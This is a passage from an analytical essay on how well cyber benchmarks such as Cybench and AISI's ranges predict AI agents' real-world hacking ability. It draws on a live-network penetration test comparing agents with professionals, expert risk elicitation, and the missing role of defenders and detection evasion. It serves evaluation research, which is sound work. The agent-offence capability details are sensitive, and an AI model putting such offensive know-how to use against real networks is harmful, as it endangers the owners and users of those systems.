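ln(P_k / (1 − P_k)) = θ − b_k

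Here P_k is the chance of passing milestone k once the agent reaches it. Suppose ten runs reach the fourth milestone, six pass it, and three of those six pass the fifth. The fifth milestone's success rate is then 3 in 6. Counting all ten runs would give 3 in 10 and make the milestone look 0.85 logits harder than it is.

Even with this correction, the nine milestones aren't independent tasks, because they belong to the same network and what an agent learns at one may help it at the next. The late milestones also have few results, all from runs that went well earlier. The method is harder to apply to Zero Energy, which has no planted route, so nobody can list the steps in advance. An evaluator could still score broad stages, such as obtaining a first set of credentials.

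### Agents and professionals on a real network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested people and AI agents on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. Several AI agents also searched the network, including two configurations of ARTEMIS, a new scaffold that can run many helper agents at once. Each valid vulnerability earned points for its technical complexity plus 1 to 8 points for its severity.

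| Solver | Rank among 15 | Total score | Submissions that were valid | Cybench success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 of 13 | – |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 95.2 | 9 of 11 | – |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | 48.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | – |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 23.6 | 4 of 7 | 35% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 4 of 5 | 45.9% |

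Three other scaffolds found nothing. Two refused the task, and one stalled while still exploring the network.

Cybench scores predicted these results poorly. GPT-5 did almost equally well on Cybench in ARTEMIS and in CyAgent (the percentages fit 18 and 17 of 37 challenges), but ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as much as CyAgent on the real network. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS kept working by summarising its progress and starting new sessions, an ability that short challenges hardly test. Within CyAgent, GPT-5 had a higher Cybench score than Claude Sonnet 4 but scored lower on the real network. However, each configuration ran only once, and Lin and colleagues say that their samples are too small for meaningful significance tests.

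The agents submitted more false reports than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required using such an interface, but ARTEMIS missed it. Both ARTEMIS configurations used the command line to exploit an old server whose web page modern browsers refused to load. None of the professionals exploited that server, although six found the same flaw on a newer one. This looks like differential item functioning in both directions, caused by the interface rather than the flaw.

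A follow-up experiment helps to explain why short tasks transferred badly. Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They then had ARTEMIS, running GPT-5, search for each flaw at five levels of hints, with up to two hours per search. It found the flaw in seven of the 12 searches with the three more specific levels, but in only one of the eight with the two vaguest. The agent could usually exploit a flaw once it knew roughly what to look for. A CTF challenge gives that kind of hint by design, because the solver knows that the program contains a weakness. A scale built from such challenges probably measures exploitation much better than search.

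The results also can't be used to estimate each vulnerability's difficulty. The professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which were reported by only one or two people each. A missing report, like a missing solve on a competition scoreboard, doesn't show whether the person tried to find that vulnerability.

### From Cybench tasks to probabilities of harm

Some risk analysts ask experts to estimate what performance on short tasks implies about real attacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied one step of a criminal attack on a large company, developing and deploying malware. Forecasters had put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%. Murray and colleagues chose five Cybench tasks with first solve times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each task, experts estimated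 the chance of success if that task were the hardest the criminals' model could solve.

Seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two experts' responses because those experts had misread the question. The experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the models available at the time, and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

The argument uses "hardest" as if tasks had the same order of difficulty for humans and agents. An expert told that a model's limit is the two-hour task will assume that it can solve the 7-minute and 42-minute tasks but not the four-hour one. If the order is different for agents, that description may not fit any model. For example, if the correlation between the log of human first solve time and agent difficulty were 0.6, about 30% of task pairs would be in the opposite order for agents.

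Murray and colleagues support the assumption with tests of five models on Cybench. Every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes, and the models solved few of the longer ones. These results broadly agree with the human order. However, four of the five tasks shown to the experts took the first team longer than 32 minutes, and the models failed too many tasks of that length for their results to show which are harder.

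Experts may also rely on how hard a task is for humans when they imagine what else the model can do. A person who solves a five-hour challenge probably has broad security skills, but an agent might solve it through fast trial and error or with the help of a published write-up. Neither would necessarily help criminals build working malware.

The follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine attack scenarios and adds a second benchmark. Nine experts gave estimates for one scenario, then revised them after discussion. They disagreed more about AI's effect as the benchmark tasks got harder. The follow-up advises against using its exact figures for decisions, which seems right. Mythos Preview has also solved every Cybench task, so any estimate tied to Cybench would give every stronger model the same probability, however much better it did on a cyber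 range.

### What benchmarks have got right

Models that improve on benchmarks have often improved at more realistic work too. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, including AISI's ranges, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In Anthropic's own tests on real software, it was also much better than earlier models at developing exploits, which most of the benchmarks measure.

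The evidence about finding unknown flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, many of which had used Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model. In the heavily audited program curl, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four false ones.

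Short tasks can also rank models correctly but mislead readers about what the models can complete. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench, but it completed 29.2% of runs on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of end-to-end operations. Mythos 5, which is modestly stronger on other security tests, completed 36.7%, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. The shorter tests would suggest the same order, but nobody could have predicted these success rates from a Cybench score.

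### Defenders, detection and unclear goals

The main objection to these scales is that they leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. A security team can notice an intruder, block an account or disconnect a machine, but none of AISI's published ranges has such a team. Even on the live university network, IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have stopped.

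Avoiding detection may well be a separate ability from exploitation. On Irregular's short evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was clearly better at exploitation. A single ability estimate would predict that Astra is better at both. If success against a defended network depends on evasion, Astra's improvement on Zero Energy could overstate how much more dangerous it is against such a network.

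The goals also differ, because agents on the university network had to decide which machines to investigate and which findings to pursue further, rather than find a single flag. ARTEMIS sometimes reported a minor problem and moved on, missing a much more serious one on the same machine. Zero Energy tests some of this judgement, because models were given only a high-level goal and had to find their own route, but success still had a fixed definition.

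Targets described as "hardened" can also differ in difficulty. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra could not breach the fully hardened targets, but it solved AISI's hardened range in every completed run. Differences in the targets, starting access and budgets could all account for this. We can't tell which matters most without results from the same agents on both sets of targets.

An evaluator could measure how much difficulty defenders add by running the same agents on the same range with and without defenders. If an agent completed 9 of 10 runs on the undefended version and 3 of 10 on the defended one, the defenders would add about 3 logits of difficulty, with a standard error of about 1.3. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Testing several generations of models on those ranges would show whether the added difficulty shrinks as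 agents get better at short tasks.
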